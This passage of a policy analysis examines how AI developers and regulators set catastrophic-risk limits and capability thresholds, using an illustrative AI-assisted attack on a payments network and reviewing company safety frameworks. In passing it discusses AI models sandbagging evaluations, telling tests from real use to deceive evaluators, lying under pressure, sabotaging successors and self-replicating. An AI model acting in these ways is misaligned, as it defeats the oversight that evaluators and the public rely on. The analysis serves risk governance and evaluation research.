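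These forecasts can't confirm or refute the 0.16 in the payments table, because killing a tenth of humanity and costing businesses $1 billion are at opposite ends of Kaplan and Garrick's curve. AIRO tracks smaller harms, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, but adds them up over many incidents. A developer could still use such forecasts as a rough check on a whole collection of scenarios. If its probabilities for the scenarios in which AI kills a tenth of humanity added up to 20% by 2050, the developer would need to explain why its total was so much higher than the experts' 2%.

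The Institute argues that AI forecasts can be trusted because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, on the Institute's forecasting test. Skill at forecasting ordinary events is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. A test can score only questions whose answers are known, and telling a true risk of 0.01% a year from one of 0.1% would take thousands of comparable years. A direct forecast also gives a developer little to act on, because it does not show which step toward harm a safeguard should block.

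### Objections and replies

The workshop paper contains many of the best objections to quantitative estimates. Malcolm Murray, who led the SaferAI work, is one of its lead authors, so several of the objections are concessions by the modellers.

Some critics complain that the numbers are invented. Multiplying ten guesses produces a figure that looks exact, but small changes in the guesses can change it greatly. Murray and colleagues partly agree, and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They argue that numbers still help people see where they disagree. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to revise the model. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it does not make them accurate enough to justify approving a release. When the high end of a range is 200 times the low end, the estimate shows whether the risk is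 acceptable only if the accepted level lies outside the range.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the experts' answers. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline without it, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every test task, however hard. An expert who disagrees with everyone else ought to be less certain, so the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert, so some outliers were about as confident as those in the middle. Discussion and averaging can reduce individual mistakes but do little to correct a mistake that most of the nine experts share.

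Simulated experts are cheaper than human experts, and their probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the simulated experts are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. In one check, Murray and colleagues found that estimates based on two different benchmarks agreed to within 3.6 percentage points, though both could still be wrong.

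The link between benchmarks and real harm is weaker still. The cyber models used only two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither has much to do with negotiating a ransom, but the researchers had to choose one. They chose Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well criminals can encrypt data, but they concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. Participants at the workshop thought benchmarks were most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely anyone is to use it. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between AI models once the best ones solve nearly every task.

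The modellers reply that better evidence is often unavailable. Nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a trial, and trials cannot measure models that don't exist yet. This defence is fair for espionage but weaker for the payments attack, where the developer has a replica of the network and can measure entry and spread directly. There, the developer needs expert judgement mainly for the number of attempts. But if a model deliberately performs badly, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, even direct tests will make every estimate that relies on them too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh all the other uncertainties in a large risk model.

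The remaining problem is validation, because engineers can compare a model of flood damage with records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, and the payments example shows why this could work. If the figures for the new AI model are right, criminals should break into the operator's systems about 16 times a year and stop the network about three times. Without the AI model, they should break in four times a year and stop the network less than once every two years. A year without a catastrophe would be likely either way (85% with the AI model and 98% without it), but a year without a stoppage would have a probability of only 4% with the AI model, compared with 67% without it.

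A first year without incident would therefore be strong evidence that the estimates were too high, unless the operator had improved its defences in the meantime. But this evidence would come only after the release, so it cannot replace the trials and the recovery drill.

How accurate an estimate must be also depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about total damage and still agree on which safeguard would help most. In the payments example, halving the chance of a long outage halves the risk whether the true figure is 0.16, 0.28 or 0.38 catastrophes a year, so the operator can invest in backups without knowing which is right. Errors in the estimate matter more when the developer is deciding whether to release, so it should use a figure near the top of the plausible range for that decision.

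## Deciding how much risk is too much

The payments model is estimated to add 0.14 catastrophes a year. To determine whether its developer should release it, somebody has to decide how much added risk is acceptable. If the limit is 0.01 a year, an illustrative figure like the others, the safeguards must remove 0.13 of the 0.14, or about 93% of the added risk.

Meeting the limit is difficult because the model's effects on attempts, entry and spread multiply. Safeguards that halved each effect, so that each factor rose by 50% instead of 100%, would still leave about 0.05 added catastrophes a year, nearly five times the limit. The limit allows each factor to rise by only about 14%. If the three factors also rise and fall together, the added risk without safeguards is 0.26 catastrophes a year, and safeguards must remove 96% of it.

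### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues consider a limit like this more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. Risk limits can also measure different dangers in the same unit, whereas a company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable. The company can still choose the cheapest safeguards that work.

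Estimates of risk are still unreliable, partly because different parties hold the relevant information. The payments developer can test how much its model helps with entry, but the police may know much more about how many groups are planning an attack. A strict limit also gives developers a reason to estimate low. A developer whose model adds 0.02 catastrophes a year, for a total of 0.04, could meet the limit by lowering its guess at the number of attempts by a quarter. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the estimate to a different assessor, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

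They advise companies to set a limit on risk, work out how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release the model. The limit on risk should inform the threshold but not determine it, because a company may have good reasons to distrust the risk estimate.

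In the payments case, without safeguards, the added risk reaches 0.01 when the model raises the chance of entry from 20% to about 23% and raises the other two factors by the same proportion. A trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. The developer could not run a trial that large, so it would have to treat any clear sign that the model helps as crossing the threshold.

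### Berkeley's numbers

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, avoid the problem by setting limits on what evaluators can measure. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, would call a model's risk intolerable if, at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, it does one of the following:

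- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy or completeness of the attacker's plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- takes a novice at least halfway to an expert's performance, if that is a gain of at least 10 points.

The rule that applies depends on how the evaluators score the model. The researchers wanted a limit above the smallest detectable effect, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for small effects. They also wanted it well below the point at which a novice performs like an expert, which Anthropic then used as its red line. The gap leaves a margin of safety for abilities that testers fail to bring out and for improvements that users make later. This margin matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer cannot recall.

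For some risks, Raman and colleagues would ignore the model's safeguards altogether, since users could get around almost all of those available at the time. A developer under such a rule would get no credit for removing 93% of the added risk. The figures are provisional, and the 25 points roughly match an earlier Anthropic warning level. The researchers defend the figures as "good, not perfect", arguing that waiting for better data could mean waiting for a disaster.

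The payments model shows how such figures can mislead, although Berkeley did not write them for cyberattacks. The model raises the chance of entry by 20 points and the chance of spread by 10, so it passes the first rule at both steps. It raises the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.4%, far less than 25 points, yet catastrophes become eight times as frequent. The model might fail the third rule. If expert hackers get in 60% of the time without AI, a model that lifts novices from 20% to 40% has taken them halfway to expert level. None of the rules counts attempts, so a model that attracts thousands of new attackers looks no worse than one that attracts none.

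Another of their limits concerns models that deceive their evaluators. As a proxy for deception, they propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is safe. They have less confidence in this limit, because a model hiding its abilities could answer at random and score 50%.

### What a limit has to specify

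A limit of "0.01 a year" is still ambiguous, because it could apply to the total risk or only to the risk a new model adds. If it applied to the total, the payments network would exceed it even if the developer withheld the model, because the baseline is already 0.02. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the added risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They would express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

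The result then depends on the baseline. If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten releases that each add 0.009 would all meet the limit, even though together they would raise the frequency of catastrophes from 0.02 to 0.11 a year. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". A baseline without AI models, like the one in the state laws, prevents it.

Another choice is whether the limit covers one model or the whole industry. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week. If either had held back, criminals would have used the other's model, so each developer can truthfully report that its release added nothing, even though the two releases together added 0.14. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in counting competitors' expected releases, because each company could then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.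 An industry-wide limit avoids this, but someone has to divide it among the companies.

The period a limit covers also matters. At a rate of 0.01 added catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one over ten years is about 9.5%. A yearly limit suits companies' planning, but it could fail to count a weapon that takes several years to develop with a model's help. A limit over a model's lifetime would count that weapon, but an open-weight model's lifetime has no clear end.

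The limit must also be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios. American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the dangers of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. If the payments developer applied its limit of 0.01 separately to 20 kinds of attack, it would accept up to 0.2 catastrophes a year.

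Finally, the developer has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. Raman and colleagues mention both the average and the upper end of the plausible range, and recommend more testing if the range includes the limit. The upper end is the better choice for a catastrophe, because being wrong about the average could cost other people a billion dollars.

None of this explains why the limit should be 0.01 and not 0.001. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries. A few had examined the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Shipping regulators tried to weigh risks against benefits systematically. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI because revenue would miss much of the value of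 a scientific discovery.

### From 50 deaths to extinction

The limit on an accident's probability should fall as the harm grows, but regulators disagree about how quickly. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵ / N² a year. An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have an annual probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million. Across industries and countries, the probability that regulators accept for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

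These differences become absurd at the scale of extinction. The table starts from the British figure for accidents that kill 50 people, above which the risk is intolerable, and extends it in both ways:

| Deaths | Yearly limit, falling in proportion to deaths | Yearly limit, falling with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
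| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

The two limits for extinction differ by a factor of 160 million, and no record of industrial accidents can show which is right. Nobody could check whether a model met either limit. Suppose an analyst calculates that a model meets the looser one, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the analysis is seriously wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in a billion, 800 times the limit.

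Scaling the risk limit by the number of deaths also ignores whether people could respond to the harm afterwards. Extinction would count the same as 160 million accidents that kill 50 people each. After the first few accidents, people could compensate the families, find the cause and tighten the rules. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, and it would also prevent future generations from being born. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms, but they do not say how large.

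Taken literally, the scaled limits would probably stop frontier AI development. The expert panel in the previous section gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, or roughly 1 in 1,200 a year. Under the looser scale, the limit would be 1 in 80 billion a year. Stopping may be the right policy, but the case for it has to rest on what extinction would mean and how likely it is, not on a figure taken from industrial plants beside the Thames. For harms like these, it is more practical to restrict the steps that lead to them, for example by forbidding a model to alter its successor's training without human approval.

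### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if it could not meet that standard. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as securing models against theft by states.

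The main reason it gave was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones take the lead, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to build.

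A footnote weakened the old promise by allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic has replaced the promise with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which assess both the overall risk and the added risk from its models. If a low added risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic can therefore release a model even if it reports that the overall risk is unacceptable.

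Williams and Freund, in an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, think this makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports. They still prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much harsher. He objects that nothing in the policy blocks a release, and that Anthropic itself judges whether it has made the "strong argument" for a model's safety that the policy sometimes calls for, since a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough.

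The collective action argument is reasonable, but it resembles the case of the two developers who each added nothing. Any company that believes it is more responsible than its competitors can use the argument, and if they all do, nobody limits the total risk. The argument therefore mainly supports a limit that binds everyone, and Williams and Freund say it implies that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The bill Anthropic drafted later that year falls well short of that, since it would let a court block a model only if a catastrophe were imminent.

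### Who should decide

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers still write their own acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with sections for companies to complete. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could complete every section and still choose a limit that allows far too much risk.

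Developers know their models best, but most of the harm from a mistake would fall on others. At the illustrative limit, the payments model would cause average losses of at least $10 million a year, mostly to businesses that had no say in its release. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the more legitimate judges. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could withstand might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

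Many politicians and campaigners now agree that governments should set the limits on AI risk. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends that the government, accountable to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it lists in British policy is that acceptable harm and risk thresholds are undefined. In the United States, a coalition asked the Senate, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), to let the government rather than AI companies set binding standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, now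 that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor has revised it. But the regulator would still have to decide how much risk justifies blocking a model.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would give regulators a common hazard scale. Within six months, federal agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal models the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners inside AI companies would check the safeguards.

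Because the scale measures hazard, examiners could place the payments model on it after a trial on the replica. The agencies would still have to decide how much risk may remain with each level's safeguards in place. Six months is not long for that, given that America's nuclear regulator spent years trying to define a "large release" and failed.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Legislators would create powers in advance, first to demand information and further testing and then, if necessary, to restrict computing power. Limits on AI research would tighten as the AI worked more independently of people. These rules would also bind Microsoft's competitors, which would solve the problem Anthropic described, at least within one country.

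A different approach is to set red lines, or categorical prohibitions, which do not require anyone to choose an acceptable probability. This makes them attractive for harms as large as extinction, but they need clear definitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three research and policy organisations launched in 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines internationally. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks should never be permitted and whether each prohibition could be defined, measured and enforced.

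"No AI may enable a catastrophic cyberattack" would be a poor red line because it is as vague as the original memo about the payments network. "No AI may copy itself to outside computers without permission" is better because investigators can observe whether it has happened. Raman and colleagues would still set the threshold several steps before self-replication, so regulators would still need tests and a margin of safety. Prohibitions work best when the forbidden ability has few good uses. Banning models that can break into the payments network would also take them away from the operator's staff, who could use them to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

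## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Most AI companies' safety frameworks consist mainly of if-then rules and set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If a company finds a certain dangerous ability in a model, it must apply certain safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), thresholds also help determine when developers should pause or restrict development. The payments developer could apply an if-then rule without knowing how many criminals are planning an attack, but it would need a definition of the ability that testers can use.

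### From a threat model to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. Applied to the payments model, it would have five steps:

1. Staff write a threat model, which explains how hacking ability could lead to severe harm, and set a threshold for that ability.
2. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the real one.
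3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study, such as testing by human experts.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards against each one and measure how well they work.
5. The group makes a second judgement, on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for better safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

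OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger and requires adequate safeguards before the model is released. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, the framework requires it to halt further development.

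The first judgement is about what the model can do, and a trial on the replica network could largely settle it. The second is about how much risk remains, a question the capability threshold seemed to avoid. At the illustrative limit of 0.01 added catastrophes a year, the safeguards had to remove about 93% of the added risk, but "sufficiently minimize" gives no such figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework's structure but objects that its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

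OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

The first judgement can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it. A high score therefore leads to more investigation, while a low score may end it, so low scores most need checking. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users could get out of a model. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this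 out.

### What each company looks for

Twelve developers appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but companies define the dangerous abilities in different ways:

| Company | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
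|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a threat without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
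| Anthropic, July 2026 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, or can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | No threshold | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the rate of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can automate any Google team working on AI at a similar cost |
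| Meta, April 2026 | Contributes to a catastrophic chemical or biological outcome | Contributes to a catastrophic cyber outcome | No separate domain |

The fifth company, xAI, instead set limits on how a model behaves. Its August 2025 framework allowed the release of a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

The model in the payments example makes losses above $1 billion eight times as frequent, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so helping criminals break into networks would not by itself cross any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic could still discuss the danger in a Risk Report, because the threats in its policy are only the minimum that these reports must cover.

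Two reviewers could disagree about whether the payments model crosses OpenAI's cyber threshold. Criminals make twice as many attempts with the model and succeed more often, which suggests that it has removed a bottleneck. If people still direct every step, a reviewer could object that the model has not automated the attack. But the word "including" in OpenAI's definition makes automation one example of removing a bottleneck, so the case that the model crosses the threshold is probably stronger.

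OpenAI's two documents also tie almost identical abilities to very different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document's definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the legal document's top cyber tier repeats the framework's Critical threshold nearly word for word, and its middle biology tier repeats the High threshold just as closely. The same ability can cause harm on both scales, so there is some reason to share a threshold. But smaller attacks are usually more likely than larger ones, so safeguards that are sufficient under the Preparedness Framework may not be sufficient under the legal document.

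Google DeepMind (2025) revised its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. Including "expected harm" in the threshold ties capability more closely to risk, but testers must then estimate how many people would misuse a model before they can tell whether it has crossed the threshold. The latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones in some domains. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It also reports that the company merged its misalignment and AI research domains.

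OpenAI's wording is likely to change. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. In September, OpenAI was still judging models by the existing Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

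### How much help is "significant"?

Anthropic's first biological threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definition is fairly clear about who is helped and what they must be able to do, but it does not specify how much help is significant or how to measure it.

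Suppose testers divide a harmless stand-in project into ten stages. Novices complete four stages on average without the model and six with it, while experts without it complete eight. No novice in either group finishes the project. Whether the model appears to help novices depends on the measure, because it raises the average number of stages they complete by 50% but does not raise the number of projects they finish.

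The Berkeley limits described earlier would at least make the disagreement explicit. The model has taken novices halfway to expert performance, which Raman and colleagues would call intolerable, but it has not raised their chance of finishing by even one percentage point, let alone 25. Anthropic's words "create/obtain and deploy" suggest that the threshold concerns the whole project. A cautious reviewer might still count progress on individual stages, because a slightly better model could enable some novices to finish.

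The threshold also lacks a baseline, so whether a model reaches it could depend on whether the comparison group may use last year's models. Either Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons or OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021 would fix this.

Anthropic also uses "significantly" to describe what the safeguards should achieve. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Someone who reads the word loosely could therefore argue both that a model is below the threshold and that weak safeguards are enough.

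The lack of a specified amount in the threshold matters less when a company applies the safeguards anyway. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against these weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests, at least as strong as they are now, so it does not need to know exactly how far past the threshold a model is. But a developer that wants to show that a model needs no such protections needs a more precise definition, which specifies what result would rule the capability out.

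### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is partly numerical, and a model can cross it in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the usual rate. Automated research must plausibly have a lot to do with the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

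Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year train with three times as much computing power as the year before and use methods that are three times as efficient. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

The result is a ninefold "effective scale-up", because matching it with the old methods would take nine times as much computing power. A second ordinary year would multiply this by nine again:

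9 × 9 = 81

So the threshold corresponds to an 81-fold scale-up in one year. Because progress compounds, an 18-fold scale-up in a year would be only about 32% faster than usual (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.32).

The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. If AI speeds up the search for better methods while computing power still grows threefold, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach 81. That improvement would ordinarily take three years. Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

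Anthropic compares the new rate with two baselines, and progress must be twice as fast as both. The first is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the second is the fastest rate it has seen, without such help, over at least three generations of models. The second baseline matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. If a chip shortage would have cut the yearly scale-up from ninefold to threefold, but help from AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, since a ninefold increase is two successive threefold increases. Yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count such a case, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the help from AI.

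That is a reasonable way to detect runaway acceleration, but it could give little warning. If the shortage ended, progress at a company that already depended on AI for its research might speed up within months. Anthropic can act earlier, because the definition covers a doubling it "expects" as well as one it has observed. It also has a separate threshold, which does not depend on the speed of research, for AI systems that could sabotage their successors.

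The rate of progress is hard to measure. The policy refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index, and staff must judge how much of any acceleration comes from automation and how much from new hires or extra chips. The expected rate also becomes more speculative each year, as the period without significant help from AI grows more distant.

Anthropic has repeatedly struggled with the definition. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its new policy that month referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. After readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, Anthropic revised it in April to rule out a reading in which AI only doubled researchers' productivity. When it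 revised the threshold again in July, it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI sets a higher threshold for speed than Anthropic does. One of its two tests for Critical is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold scale-up, a year at five times that speed would bring a 9⁵-fold scale-up, or about 59,000-fold. Progress could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it passed OpenAI's.

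OpenAI's threshold would trigger a later but stronger response than Anthropic's. OpenAI must halt development at its threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to strengthen its security, log all critical AI development and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It promises to delay development, if necessary, only when it has a clear lead or when all competitors with similar models can make a strong case for their safety.

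### The grades from outside

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%, so differences between companies explain only part of the low scores. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks.

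The study grades documents, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company has removed 35% of the danger. A company could describe good safeguards badly or ignore an excellent framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than documents. Its winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of experts graded eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (C+ overall), Google DeepMind (C), and Meta and xAI (D). Because the overall grade combines all six areas, a company could improve it by protecting whistleblowers, for example, without making its thresholds any clearer.

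Both gradings predate the 2026 changes at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's new policy would probably score lower on pausing development, since it now promises a delay only under certain conditions, but it might score higher for its regular Risk Reports. Meta announced that it has added a section on loss of control.

### Fixed tests and moving targets

Critics often object that the terms of capability thresholds are not tied to agreed measurements. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance but does not list them in its framework. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Two companies could therefore use different tests on equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider could not easily tell which was right. A company under pressure to release a model could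 also decide, after a bad result, that the test was poor. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, noting that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Developers reply that fixed tests go out of date. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a rule that testing must leave a sixfold safety buffer, measured in computing power, because nobody could reliably predict how large the buffer should be. Finally, it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", after deciding that the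 original level of ability did not justify stronger safeguards.

xAI's 2025 framework shows that a fixed number can also be a poor one. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). For loss of control, xAI required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone can check whether a model meets that limit, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

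The developers are right that tests must change, but this doesn't justify leaving undefined what they measure. Aviation regulators have kept the one-in-a-billion limit for decades while aircraft have changed greatly. An AI company could likewise define its threshold as a specific increase in novices' success rate over a fixed baseline, and update the tasks as models improve. It could also publish the test and the pass mark before seeing a new model's results, which would make an inconvenient test harder to discard.

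For the payments model, testers could measure the share of attackers at a stated skill level who get into the replica within two weeks, with and without the model. They would have to rebuild the replica when the real network changes. They could then run an older model on both versions of the replica to see whether a lower success rate meant that the new model was safer or only that the test had become harder.

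## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Since May 2025, companies have had to apply their thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research to real models. In each area, they had to decide whether a model had reached the threshold even though the test results supported more than one answer.

### Hacking: OpenAI's Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated every earlier model High or lower. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the definition of Critical, which depends partly on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened" systems without human help. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

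The usual tests had become too easy to settle this question. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tested. Astra may have relied partly on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

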